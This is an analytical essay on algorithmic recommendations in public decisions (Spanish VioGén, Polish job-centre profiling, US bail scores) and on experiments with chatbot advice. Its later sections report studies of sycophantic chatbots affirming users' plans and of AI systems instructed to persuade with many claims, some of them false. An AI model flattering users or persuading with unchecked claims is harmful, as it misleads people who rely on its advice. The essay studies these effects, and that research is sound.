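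The result holds only if the AI system is less capable than the board, since otherwise asking the board would be pointless. The firm must also be unable to prevent or observe the system's use, and severance pay must be limited, because an executive with a generous enough payment would not fear dismissal. Ferreira and Li did not test the model on real boards, but they cite experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) in which people who could see an AI answer largely stopped saying "I don't know". These participants answered far more questions, were right less often and felt more confident. Referrals could therefore fall even where asking for help carries no risk.

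In the flood region, an engineer who used to call the commissioner's office when he had doubts about a pump can now ask an AI system instead, and nobody above him learns about his doubts. The region could let the commissioner see what engineers ask the AI system it provides, but engineers who feared looking incompetent might then use a different system.

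## How often algorithmic recommendations become official decisions

Officials in Spain, Poland and the United States have had the final say over scores or recommendations that formulas computed for each case. Polish job-centre counsellors changed fewer than one result in a hundred. Spanish police officers changed about one in twenty, and a judge in Wisconsin departed from the recommendation in about one case in four. All three formulas add up points for recorded facts, so differences in technology probably explain little of this variation. The officials' workload, their other sources of information and the rules for disagreeing probably explain more.

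### Police officers and VioGén in Spain

VioGén is the Spanish Interior Ministry's system for managing reports of violence against women by partners and former partners. It has operated since 2007 everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country. When a woman reports violence, an officer interviews her, looks at other evidence and fills in a questionnaire, which has had 35 yes-or-no items since 2019. VioGén converts the weighted sum of the answers into a risk level, which determines her protection, from follow-up calls at the lowest level to round-the-clock surveillance at the highest.

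Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) reports that officers keep the automatic level in 95 per cent of cases, and attributes the figure to a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona. Elsewhere the audit says that 95 per cent of officers leave the score alone. These claims differ, because if every officer changed one case in twenty, only the first would be true. A New York Times investigation, reprinted in The Star in August 2024, attributes the same figure to Spanish officials without giving a date or data for it. The officials may have measured the rate again or repeated a ten-year-old figure.

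Officers can raise the level but not lower it, so the 95 per cent includes every case in which they thought the level was too high. The 2014 study also predates both the version of the formula that researchers fitted to cases from late 2015 and the homicide scale that the ministry added in 2019.

The officer may know things that the questionnaire does not capture. In January 2022, Lobna Hemid reported that her husband had beaten her with a piece of broken furniture. VioGén rated her at low risk, the police accepted the rating, and seven weeks later he killed her. Police noted in a report that she was tired during questioning and wanted to go home, and her neighbours told the New York Times that nobody had interviewed them. The formula gives a hurried "no" the same weight as a considered one, but an officer could have treated her answers as incomplete.

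The New York Times found the risk levels of 98 women who were later killed, and 55 of them (56 per cent) were at one of the two lowest levels. But those two levels accounted for between 83 and 94 per cent of active cases in the years from 2015 to 2024 for which Eticas and the newspaper give figures. A woman at a higher level was therefore several times as likely to be killed, so the levels are informative. The ministry objects to this kind of analysis because some killings came more than a year after the first assessment or involved a different partner.

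Officers could hardly have prevented most of the deaths at the low risk levels by overriding a little more often. VioGén had assessed 247 of the women killed between 2007 and 2024, or about 14 a year. If 56 per cent of them were at the two lowest levels, about eight women a year were killed at levels that had some 60,000 active cases in 2021. Repeat assaults are a fairer test of an officer's judgement because they are much more common. About 8 per cent of women at the lowest level and 14 per cent at the next one reported being harmed again.

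Spain has since changed the system. According to the Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory (2025), in *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure to the dynamics*, VioGén-2 was introduced in October 2024 and a new police protocol began on 1 July 2025. The trade union federation CCOO says the protocol abolishes the lowest level, leaving low, medium, high and extreme. In effect, the ministry has overridden the formula's lowest rating in all cases instead of relying on officers to override it case by case.

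This could add a lot of work, since 45 per cent of active cases were at the lowest level in 2021. El Periódico de Ceuta's *Incremento en la protección policial a madres víctimas de violencia de género* reports 101,962 cases under police monitoring in 2024, up 22.3 per cent in a year. Madrid's regional government, the Comunidad de Madrid, has asked for a thorough review of the questionnaires because three of the last four women allegedly killed there by partners or former partners since October 2025 were classified as low risk. Four deaths are too few to show whether the new version predicts better or worse. The 95 per cent figure predates all of these changes.

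### Counsellors and the profiling of the unemployed in Poland

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could receive. Software took the answers to eight questions from existing records, a counsellor entered the answers to 16 more after an interview, and the software then proposed a profile. People in the third profile, about a third of the total, had no access to the regular programmes, and most of them were offered no other help.

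Counsellors could change the profile if they typed in a justification. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska) cites a 2015 labour ministry report in which changed profiles make up 0.58 per cent of all cases. *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) gives a matching figure from ministry data for the first half-year, when counsellors accepted 99.4 per cent of the proposed profiles. Around half of the counsellors had never changed one, and nearly a third of job centres had made no changes at all. There were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor in 2014, so a rate of 0.58 per cent comes to between one and two changes each. Changes probably became more common over time, but later work by the same researchers still puts them below 4 per cent.

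These figures miss much of the counsellors' influence, because counsellors controlled the answers that went into the formula. One question was what made it difficult for the person to take up work. Homelessness was not among the 22 possible answers, so some counsellors ticked the nearest substitute, such as "too much competition" or "health restrictions". A counsellor at one job centre made sure that homeless people were placed in the third profile whatever their automatic score. A counsellor who chooses answers to get a particular profile has real authority over the result, even though the file shows the counsellor agreeing with the formula.

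In 2019 the researchers asked one counsellor in each of 190 job centres what they did when a result seemed wrong. Eighteen per cent said they always corrected it, 40 per cent said they mostly did, and 33 per cent said they never or mostly did not. If these answers are accurate, counsellors must rarely have thought a result was wrong, or there would have been many more corrections. Counsellors may also have remembered correcting results more often than they did.

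AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that 44 per cent of job centres considered profiling useless in their daily work and that 80 per cent wanted it changed. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled against the scheme because the government, not parliament, had decided which personal data the scheme would use. The government moved to abolish the scheme by December 2019.

### Judges and pretrial risk scores in the United States

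American judges depart from risk scores much more often. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on risk assessment in criminal justice and found frequent overrides and, at most, modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They report that in the first randomised field trial, in Dane County, Wisconsin, judges who were shown the recommendation followed it 70 per cent of the time. In the trial's interim data, these judges' decisions matched the recommendation about 75.5 per cent of the time, only 5.6 points more often than when the judge did not see it.

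The Spanish and Polish figures have no such comparison group. In Poland there was no obvious way to create one, because the three profiles were introduced with the formula and counsellors had never assigned people to them without it.

Judges have good reasons to be less deferential. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the formula in the trial, uses only nine factors, while a judge also learns the circumstances of the arrest and sees the defendant. The scores are also only moderately accurate. A systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found accuracy values between 0.64 and 0.73 for six pretrial tools, including the PSA. If one defendant goes on to offend or miss court and another does not, a tool with accuracy in this range gives the first a higher score 64 to 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

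Judges who often override a risk score may still be following another adviser rather than deciding independently. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 1975 study by Ebbesen and Konečni, which found that judges claimed to weigh many factors when setting bail but relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation.

Deference can also decline over time. In Virginia, which introduced a risk score to divert low-risk offenders from prison, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that the score's influence on sentencing fell over the years. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not suggest that judges show automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's recommendation more weight than its accuracy warrants. They add that the good studies cover only a few tools, mostly in the United States.

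| System | Who decides | What the official may know that the score leaves out | Agreement rate | Source of the rate | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VioGén, Spain | Police officer, who can only raise the level | How reliable the woman's answers were, what witnesses saw | About 95% | 2014 study cited by Eticas; officials in 2024 | VioGén-2 in October 2024, four levels instead of five from July 2025 |
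| Profiling of the unemployed, Poland | Job-centre counsellor | Homelessness, criminal record, conditions attached to an answer | 99.4% | Ministry data for the first half-year, in Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues | Court ruling in 2018, abolition in 2019 |
| PSA, Dane County | Judge | Circumstances of the arrest, arguments in court | About 75.5% (70% without seeing the advice) | Interim trial data, published in 2024 | A March 2026 review still treats it as the main field trial |

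### Why officials follow the recommendation

An official with only a few minutes per case can hardly form her own judgement. In December 2014, Polish profiling interviews lasted 5.2 minutes on average, or about 20 seconds per question. A Spanish police union told the New York Times that in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims. Eticas cites research finding that officers relied more on the automatic level when the Covid-19 pandemic added to their workload.

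Disagreeing also took more work than agreeing. The Polish software let counsellors accept a proposed profile without giving a reason, but changing it required a written reason, which the ministry could inspect. The software also warned them that it recorded every change. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff feared repercussions from their supervisors if somebody later questioned a changed profile. A counsellor who corrected a profile would risk those repercussions for the benefit of the unemployed person, who had no right of appeal and often did not know they had been profiled.

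In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues that research on human oversight has concentrated on people's cognitive limitations and neglected conditions like these. She groups the influences on Polish counsellors into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Training counsellors to resist automation bias would have done little to solve the problem of five-minute interviews.

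A score can also protect an official from blame. In 2016 a judge in the Seville area refused a restraining order to Stefany González Escarraman, citing her "negligible" VioGén risk level and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later. The judge had a written basis for refusing the order, but would not have had one for overriding the score and granting an order that later seemed unnecessary.

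McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model the pressure to follow a recommendation. In their model, a recommendation changes what the decision-maker wants to do as well as what she believes, while most models of advice include only the effect on beliefs. Her preferences change because going against the recommendation has a downside for her. She may want to avoid an audit, or she may treat the recommendation as a reference point and feel worse about an error if she departed from it.

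Suppose, using invented numbers, that a judge regards releasing someone who then offends as four times as bad as detaining someone who would not have. If p is the chance that the defendant will offend, she should detain whenever 4p is greater than 1 − p, which means whenever p exceeds 20 per cent. If the algorithm recommends detention, and releasing an offender against that recommendation would feel nine times as bad as an ordinary needless detention, she detains whenever p exceeds 10 per cent. If it recommends release, and a needless detention against that recommendation would feel twice as bad as usual, she detains only when p exceeds 33 per cent.

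She will therefore follow the recommendation to detain or release any defendant whose risk she puts between 10 and 33 per cent, even if she has learned nothing about him from it. She has studied the case and formed an estimate, so she is not rubber-stamping, but the recommendation still determines the outcome.

McLaughlin and Spiess show that such a decision-maker responds too strongly to recommendations, and that an algorithm can sometimes improve her decisions by withholding them. Suppose the algorithm estimates a group of defendants' average risk at 21 per cent, and the judge's own information would split them into two equal groups with risks of 12 and 30 per cent. With no recommendation, she correctly releases the first group and detains the second. If the algorithm recommends release or detention, she follows the recommendation for both groups. The algorithm does better if it makes recommendations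 only where it has strong evidence and withholds them in borderline cases.

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2023) found evidence of this effect among bail judges in Kentucky. She compared cases where judges received an explicit recommendation with similar cases where they did not. Recommendations of leniency made judges more lenient in marginal cases. She suggests that the recommendation protected judges from blame if a released defendant committed a visible crime. If so, pressure from a recommendation may sometimes be useful, since it can offset a fear of blame that makes officials too cautious.

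### Whether overrides improve decisions

Overriding an algorithm more often improves decisions only if officials choose the right cases. Suppose an algorithm is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases and an official overrides it in 20 of the 100. If she picks the 20 at random, she corrects about four errors and creates about 16. If all errors are equally bad, then to break even she must choose cases in which the algorithm is wrong at least half the time, although it is wrong in only a fifth of cases overall.

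Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that about 90 per cent of bail judges in an American court system did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm. The court system assigns cases to judges more or less at random, and the study compared each judge with the algorithm at the same rate of release. If a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, for example, the comparison is with the 80 whom the algorithm would have released.

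To find out what set these judges apart, the researchers collected further details from case reports, such as aggravating circumstances and whether the defendant was homeless. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary of the results, the better judges were significantly less likely to release defendants who had aggravating circumstances or were charged with violence against an adult. The worse judges were significantly more likely to detain people with an address in another state, which does not predict misconduct particularly well. Adding the new details to a statistical model helped it predict the better judges' decisions but not those of the others. Both groups had access to similar information, so they seem to have differed in how they used it. This explanation is tentative because there were only 62 judges, about six of whom did better than the algorithm.

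Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) had earlier found, similarly, that judges paid too much attention to the current charge. Judges often released high-risk people charged with something minor and treated low-risk people facing a serious charge as dangerous. A model trained only to imitate the judges' decisions did better at reducing crime than the judges did, presumably because it kept their general habits without their inconsistency from case to case.

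In the Dane County trial, by contrast, overrides removed more errors than they added. Angelova and colleagues studied a different court system and measured performance differently, so the results do not strictly conflict. The trial's interim data may also come from an unusually good decision-maker.

Both studies measure success by whether released defendants offend or miss court. A judge may have other legitimate reasons for a decision, such as the effect of detention on a defendant's children, and overriding the algorithm for such a reason can look like a mistake by this measure. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the omitted payoff problem. It is smaller for bail than for sentencing, at least where the law requires judges to consider only the risk of flight or a new offence.

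One response would be to let only the better judges override the algorithm, but a court would need years to identify them. Suppose 50 of a judge's overrides each year lead to release, and a quarter of the people released this way offend or miss court. The uncertainty in that rate (its standard error) is about six percentage points. A judge whose true rate is ten points better than the algorithm's would not stand out reliably after one year, and might just do so after two. A flood commissioner who overrides her adviser a few times in a two-year term will leave too few cases for anyone to assess her judgment.

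### Knowing something the algorithm does not

Officials with useful private information may still combine it badly with the advice. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025) hypothesize that people use "naive advice weighting", in which they take a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's and keep the weights the same whether or not they have information the algorithm lacks.

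Suppose an algorithm forecasts a river level of 3.0 metres at a bridge, and the lock keeper's own guesses are usually 0.4 metres too low. On an ordinary day he guesses 2.6, averages the two numbers and predicts 2.8, which is worse than the algorithm's correct forecast. On another day the forecast is the same, but he can see fallen trees piled against the bridge that will raise the water by 0.6 metres. He now guesses 3.2, and the average is 3.1, but the river will reach 3.6. He gives the algorithm too little weight on the first day and too much on the second. He would be right both times if he started from the forecast and added only the effect of the trees.

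Balakrishnan and colleagues asked people online to predict demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. Participants tended to give the algorithm's predictions the same weight for every product, which raised their prediction error by 20 to 61 per cent. In a second experiment, telling people which facts the algorithm used reduced the error by 25 per cent, even though they could not see how it used them. In a third experiment, instructing people to depart from the algorithm only because of their private information reduced the error by 34 per cent.

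The remedy assumes that people can tell which of their information is private. A Spanish police officer can, because he fills in the questionnaire himself and knows what it leaves out. The commissioner would find this harder because she cannot easily check whether forty years of records already contain what a farmer has just told her.

### Committing in advance to defer

Evidence of this kind makes a general limit on overrides attractive. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2026 that decision-makers should commit in advance to defer to algorithmic recommendations, rather than decide case by case. An official who considers each case separately will override whenever she feels confident, and the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study presumably felt confident about most of their overrides. If she makes 20 overrides a year, feels 70 per cent sure each time and is right only 40 per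 cent of the time, she corrects eight errors and adds twelve. She would make fewer errors if she decided beforehand not to override just because she feels confident.

A commitment to defer to the algorithm would also partly help with the problem McLaughlin and Spiess describe, because the official would no longer have to weigh the blame she might face for departing from its recommendation. But if the algorithm is uninformative in borderline cases, she will follow it there too, with no chance of acting on her own information instead.

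The proposal is weakest where the official has local knowledge. In the psychologist Paul Meehl's classic example from 1954, a formula may predict very accurately that a man will go to the cinema this week, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. In Allegheny County's child protection service, a technical fault caused the system to display some incorrect risk scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when an override required a supervisor's approval. The staff could use other information about the family, and a strict commitment to defer would have removed that protection.

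A commitment to follow the algorithm could list exceptions in advance for "broken legs", facts that the algorithm doesn't take into account. Spanish police might agree to keep the automatic level unless the woman cut the interview short or an important witness was unavailable. Polish counsellors might have agreed to keep the profile unless the main obstacle to work was missing from the list of answers. These exceptions depend on facts that somebody else can check, not on how sure the official feels. They would need to be narrow. Dawes, Faust and Meehl warned in 1989 that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions.

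A commitment might also reasonably apply in only one direction. If failing to protect a woman is four times as bad as protecting her unnecessarily, an officer should raise the risk level whenever he thinks the chance of another assault is above 20 per cent. Raising it can then be worthwhile even if he is wrong most of the time. Lowering it would be justified only if he were right more than 80 per cent of the time. This is a good argument for VioGén's rule that officers may raise the level but not lower it, although officers who rarely raise it gain little from being allowed to.

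Deference does more harm when the algorithm is designed for the wrong goal. Polish law told job centres to match help to each person's needs. The ministry's internal documents show that it adjusted the formula to put about 60 per cent of people in the second profile and 20 per cent in each of the other two, partly for economic reasons. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues also found that the ministry used unreliable data, misapplied its statistical model and changed the formula to fit prior assumptions. A counsellor who had promised to defer to the formula would have been carrying out a budget decision while believing she was following an assessment of the person's needs.

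VioGén has a milder form of the same problem. Eticas reports that the system's designers set the boundaries between risk levels partly to match the number of cases at each level to the police resources available for protection. Whether a case is rated "low" therefore depends partly on how many officers Spain has. That may be a sensible way to ration protection, but an officer who defers to the risk level should know that it reflects police resources as well as estimated danger.

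A study of overrides may not show that an algorithm predicts the wrong outcome, because it usually scores both the official and the algorithm on that same outcome. Before committing to defer, a principal would need to establish separately that the predicted outcome is the one she is responsible for. The flood commissioner might reasonably promise to accept her adviser's estimate of how high the river will rise. She has less reason to promise to accept its recommendation to flood forty farms, which also depends on how it weighs farmland against houses. A vendor's update could change either output, so the promise should lapse whenever the vendor replaces the model.

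If officials always deferred to the algorithm, there would also be no overrides, which are one of the few signs that something is wrong. A ministry that sees counsellors accept 99.4 per cent of profiles could easily conclude that the formula works. The pressure that ended the Polish scheme came mainly from a digital rights group, the state audit office, the human rights commissioner and the Constitutional Court.

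## How conversational AI advice changes decisions, in experiments and in government

The formulas that officials used in Spain, Poland and Wisconsin gave them only a score or a recommendation. A chatbot built on a language model also gives reasons and answers follow-up questions, and users often reveal what they already think while talking to it. This could make its advice more influential than a score, or it could lead the chatbot to repeat the user's own view. Experiments published in 2026 have found both tendencies. Evidence about ministers and civil servants is much scarcer, and most of it concerns what they asked, not what they then decided.

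### Agreeable advice that still changed choices

*Sycophancy* in a language model is a tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. If the flood commissioner mentions that she would rather not raise a levee, a sycophantic adviser gives her reasons to leave it alone. She then makes the same decision she would have made on her own, but with more confidence.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested this with 1,510 American adults and 30 kinds of decision that economists study, such as how to invest some money, how much of $3 to give to a stranger, or what tax somebody owed. Each participant made ten of these decisions and began each by saying which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly gave them no conversation, a few minutes with an ordinary chatbot, or a few minutes with a chatbot instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

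The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since about 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. But it also brought people with opposite leanings closer together. The average choices of the two groups were 1.03 standard deviations apart without a conversation and 0.81 apart after one, a reduction of about a fifth (the standard deviation measures how widely choices vary). If the gap shrank by the same proportion for two commissioners who leaned towards raising a levee by 40 and 60 centimetres, they would end up at about 42 and 58.

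Part of this may be an artefact of the three decisions with only two possible answers, where people changing their answers at random also narrows the gap. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced those answers with a measure of how sure people were, the overall reduction was about 0.13.

The likely explanation is that 38 per cent of the considerations went against the user's leaning, and she had probably overlooked those. On problems with a correct answer, the conversations reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations. The more sycophantic chatbot raised the share of supporting considerations to 77 per cent, and the gap barely narrowed. Its users became more certain of their choices than users of the ordinary chatbot did. Their errors also fell by less, although this difference was not always statistically reliable.

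Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82 per cent of whom wrongly predicted that the conversations would push people further apart. Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable, so vendors may have little commercial reason to make their products more flattering.

Moving people closer together is an improvement only if they move towards a better answer. There is a correct answer to how much tax someone owes, but not to how much to give a stranger or how to weigh farmland against houses. When a question has no correct answer, convergence shows only that the chatbot influenced people. If one system advised every region along a river, the same effect would make their decisions more alike, even where they ought to differ because the regions have different priorities.

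### Advice that people praised but may not have followed

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot with human advisers. Of the 572 participants, about 150 served as the advisers. The others entered a lottery for £97 and decided how they would split the prize between themselves and a malaria charity. A third of them first discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, a third with a human adviser, and a third with nobody.

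People rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, each by nearly one standard deviation. Yet they pledged an average of £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

Maier and colleagues conclude that neither kind of advice changed behaviour, which is somewhat stronger than their data allow. On their figures, the chatbot could plausibly have had any effect from lowering pledges by about £10, a third of the average, to raising them by about £1, compared with no advice. The trust ratings were still a poor guide to influence, because a large and clear difference in trust did not produce a clear difference in donations.

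The chatbot's suggestions may explain this. When it proposed an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. But when the researchers asked the same model to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, it moved towards what the user had in mind. It affirmed the user's plan in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for human advisers.

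This makes it harder to find out in advance how an adviser leans. A region might test a flood adviser with short, isolated dilemmas, as Park did. The test could show a strong preference for high levees, but that preference could mostly disappear once a commissioner says she wants low ones. A later commissioner who expressed no view might receive quite different advice from the same system.

### Sharing the user's reasons but not her conclusion

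People may also choose an adviser because it seems to share their values. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) separated an adviser's conclusion from its reasoning. In the study, 121 people in the United States and Britain filled in a questionnaire about their values, then saw eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers.

In one dilemma, the participant had to choose between a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. If the participant valued caring for others above achievement, the first adviser recommended the party because being there shows care. The second also recommended the party, but because being reliable is good for one's reputation. The third appealed to the participant's values, as the first did, but recommended staying at home because caring for a friend over many years means not overextending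 yourself.

When participants chose which adviser they would want to ask, they picked the third kind 40 per cent of the time, the first 31 per cent and the second 29 per cent. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want an alternative to their own view, argued from premises they accept. But the researchers inferred from the questionnaire which option each participant would favour, without asking what they would do, so some participants may have liked the third adviser because it recommended what they already wanted.

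In either case, the principal can learn little about where the advice will lead from reasons that appeal to her values. A flood adviser could cite public safety as a reason to open the gates onto farmland, because the water would otherwise reach the town, or to keep them shut, because people live on the farms.

The participants then considered new tasks, such as answering an apology or screening job applicants, without seeing what the advisers would recommend. They no longer preferred the third adviser. They wanted no adviser in 12 per cent of choices about consulting one, 27 per cent of choices about letting it draft a message, and 38 per cent of choices about letting it act on their behalf. Participants whose questionnaires showed a stronger preference for one value over another were more likely to refuse an adviser for consulting and drafting.

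People evidently saw a difference between taking advice and handing over a task. That difference protects them only if they sometimes don't follow the advice, and the study measured which adviser they picked but not what they decided after hearing the advice.

### An AI system with instructions to persuade

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, in which the researchers told chatbots to win people over to a conclusion the researchers had chosen. Neither Conlon and Schwardmann nor Maier and colleagues gave their chatbots such an instruction. The experts in these four experiments did the persuading, and the people they tried to persuade were ordinary online participants, so the results do not show how well an AI system can persuade an expert.

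In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how far each group of humans shifted participants' ratings relative to the comparison group, and how much further the AI systems shifted them than the humans did.

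| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of an online panel | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. For the coached round, they also practised against the AI system that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at each point in their old conversations. The coaching did not improve their results by a statistically significant amount.

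The AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI systems wrote nearly 300 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation.

Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims was a better predictor of how far participants' views moved than the number of accurate claims. Participants were also bad at noticing errors, since whether they felt that their partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of its claims that were false. The comparison covers only 13 groups, so it does not prove that the number of claims causes persuasion. If it does, a briefing with more claims would sway a principal who cannot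 check them more than a briefing with fewer, even if the extra claims were false.

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI system increased the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

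These effects faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading matters a great deal for a political campaign that needs votes months later, but it would matter much less to a commissioner who signs an evacuation order an hour after reading a briefing, because her decision is final before the effect can fade.

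### Why the experiments disagree

Two of the experiments gave people nearly the same choice of how to split some money with a charity. In the experiment by Maier and colleagues, people who used the chatbot pledged less than people with no advice, by about 5 per cent of the prize, a difference that could be chance. In the one by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI system raised gifts by 21 per cent of the bonus. The most obvious difference between the experiments is that the first system was instructed to give advice and stay on the subject, while the second was instructed to increase donations by describing what they achieve. The experiments also used different models, sums and comparison groups, so the instructions may not account for the whole gap.

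A model that normally goes along with its users can evidently campaign effectively when instructed to. The commissioner does not write her adviser's standing instructions and may never see them. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly argue that even if everyone had equal access to such systems, the companies that build them could sway the outcome by deciding which positions their models promote.

People's prior views and knowledge also matter. In the policy conversations, the AI systems' lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who started out fairly opposed to the proposal and 3.7 among those who started out fairly favourable, although the second group had less room to move. The lead was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. In the lottery experiment, by contrast, participants named an amount before the conversation, and that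 amount strongly predicted what they finally gave. Most people have some idea of how generous they want to be, but few have a settled view on how to price a lottery ticket or, in the commissioner's case, how deep to drive a seepage barrier.

Who raises the question also matters. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants opened the conversation themselves, usually with a ready-made message that stated their leaning, so the chatbot had the information it needed to agree with them. The policy persuaders argued for a fixed position whatever the participant thought. A minister who asks a chatbot to comment on her plan is in the first situation, but she is in the second if she reads an argument for a plan that was written by somebody else using a chatbot.

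None of the experiments had high stakes. The largest reward was a chance to win £97, and the ratings of policy proposals had no consequences. Someone responsible for other people's safety might read more critically, but might also defer more to avoid blame, as McLaughlin and Spiess's judge does.

### Ministers who consult a chatbot

In March 2025, New Scientist reported on how Peter Kyle, then the United Kingdom's technology secretary, had used ChatGPT, drawing on records it obtained under freedom of information law. He had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts would reach the widest audience, and what terms such as "quantum" and "digital inclusion" meant, according to The Independent's *Tech secretary asks ChatGPT for policy advice*. ChatGPT replied to the question about small businesses with a list of ten obstacles, as Villegas (2025) reported in *Technology secretary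 turns to AI for advice, FOI reveals*.

These questions carry different risks. A minister can learn quickly by asking for definitions, and an error would probably come to light in the next meeting with officials. A list of obstacles could have more influence, because a department that accepts the list tends to look for ways to fix what is on it and may overlook what is missing. The published extracts don't show whether this happened, because they include only questions and answers, not what Kyle did next or what his officials had already told him.

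London Freelance's *What's been advising government on 'AI' policy?* asked whether Kyle should have declared a conflict of interest, since he was asking ChatGPT how to get more people to use products such as ChatGPT. In the advice models, this is a question about a preference gap, because a vendor gains if governments promote AI. Showing that ChatGPT's answer favored the vendor would require comparing it with other sources.

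The disclosure was also limited. The government refused the first request and granted a second, which was restricted to what Kyle had entered "in an official capacity". In *Tips on prompting ChatGPT for UK technology secretary Peter Kyle*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted that New Scientist had published only highlights of the logs and wished he could see the raw data. Extracts can show that a minister consulted a chatbot about policy, but not how often he did so or how typical those questions were. The Scottish Government (2025) said in response to a separate request that it had issued no guidance on ChatGPT to its ministers and officials since the story appeared.

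Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, told the newspaper Dagens industri in August 2025 that he often used ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat for a second opinion, for example to find out what others had done or whether to think the complete opposite. This is a sensible way to use an adviser that tends to agree, because it asks for objections directly. We have only his own account, with no logs to check it against.

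Both men used the chatbot in addition to a large staff. It could serve as the second source of information that Weber thought a ruler needed. A minister who has read a summary of the arguments against a proposal may ask her officials better questions. However, a public chatbot does not have access to the department's files, so it lacks the local knowledge in them.

### Redbox and the officials who manage a minister's reading

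The British government also built a tool called Redbox Copilot, named after the red briefcases in which ministers carry official papers. The BBC's *AI chatbot for civil servants moves a step closer* described plans for it to search government papers and condense them into briefings. Its developers hoped eventually to offer it to every civil servant. By late 2024, Redbox had more than 1,000 users in the Cabinet Office and the technology department.

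In British government, a minister's *private office* is the small team of officials who decide which papers reach her and in what order. *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence*, an early 2025 paper from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, argues that tools like Redbox weaken this arrangement. A minister who wants to learn about a subject can ask the tool instead of commissioning a paper and waiting for it, and her private office has no say in what she reads.

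The Institute for Government sees advantages in this, because better-informed ministers can challenge their officials. It also expects some ministers to pick up superficial talking points and become too attached to them, which would make it harder for officials to advise them well. Agenda control would pass from the private office to the minister and the tool together, and the minister's share would depend on whether she knew what to ask. The paper describes expectations and does not measure what ministers have done.

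Officials' use of such tools could influence ministers' decisions without the ministers noticing. A civil servant might ask a language model to write the first draft of a submission, the document that sets out options and recommends one. The Institute for Government warns that the draft may give some political principles priority over others without making the trade-off explicit. If the official does not question it, the minister may receive a recommendation based on assumptions she would reject. She has no reason to suspect this, because the document bears the name of an official she trusts.

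Officials may also become less able to catch such problems. The Institute for Government points out that junior officials have traditionally built expertise by gathering and summarising evidence, which is the work language models do fastest. It suggests either reserving some of that work for juniors or training them another way, such as by sending them to work in front-line services. It expects unwritten knowledge to become the most valuable, such as how hospital staff really respond to a target. This is close to local knowledge, and officials could still offer it to ministers when chatbots can supply the rest.

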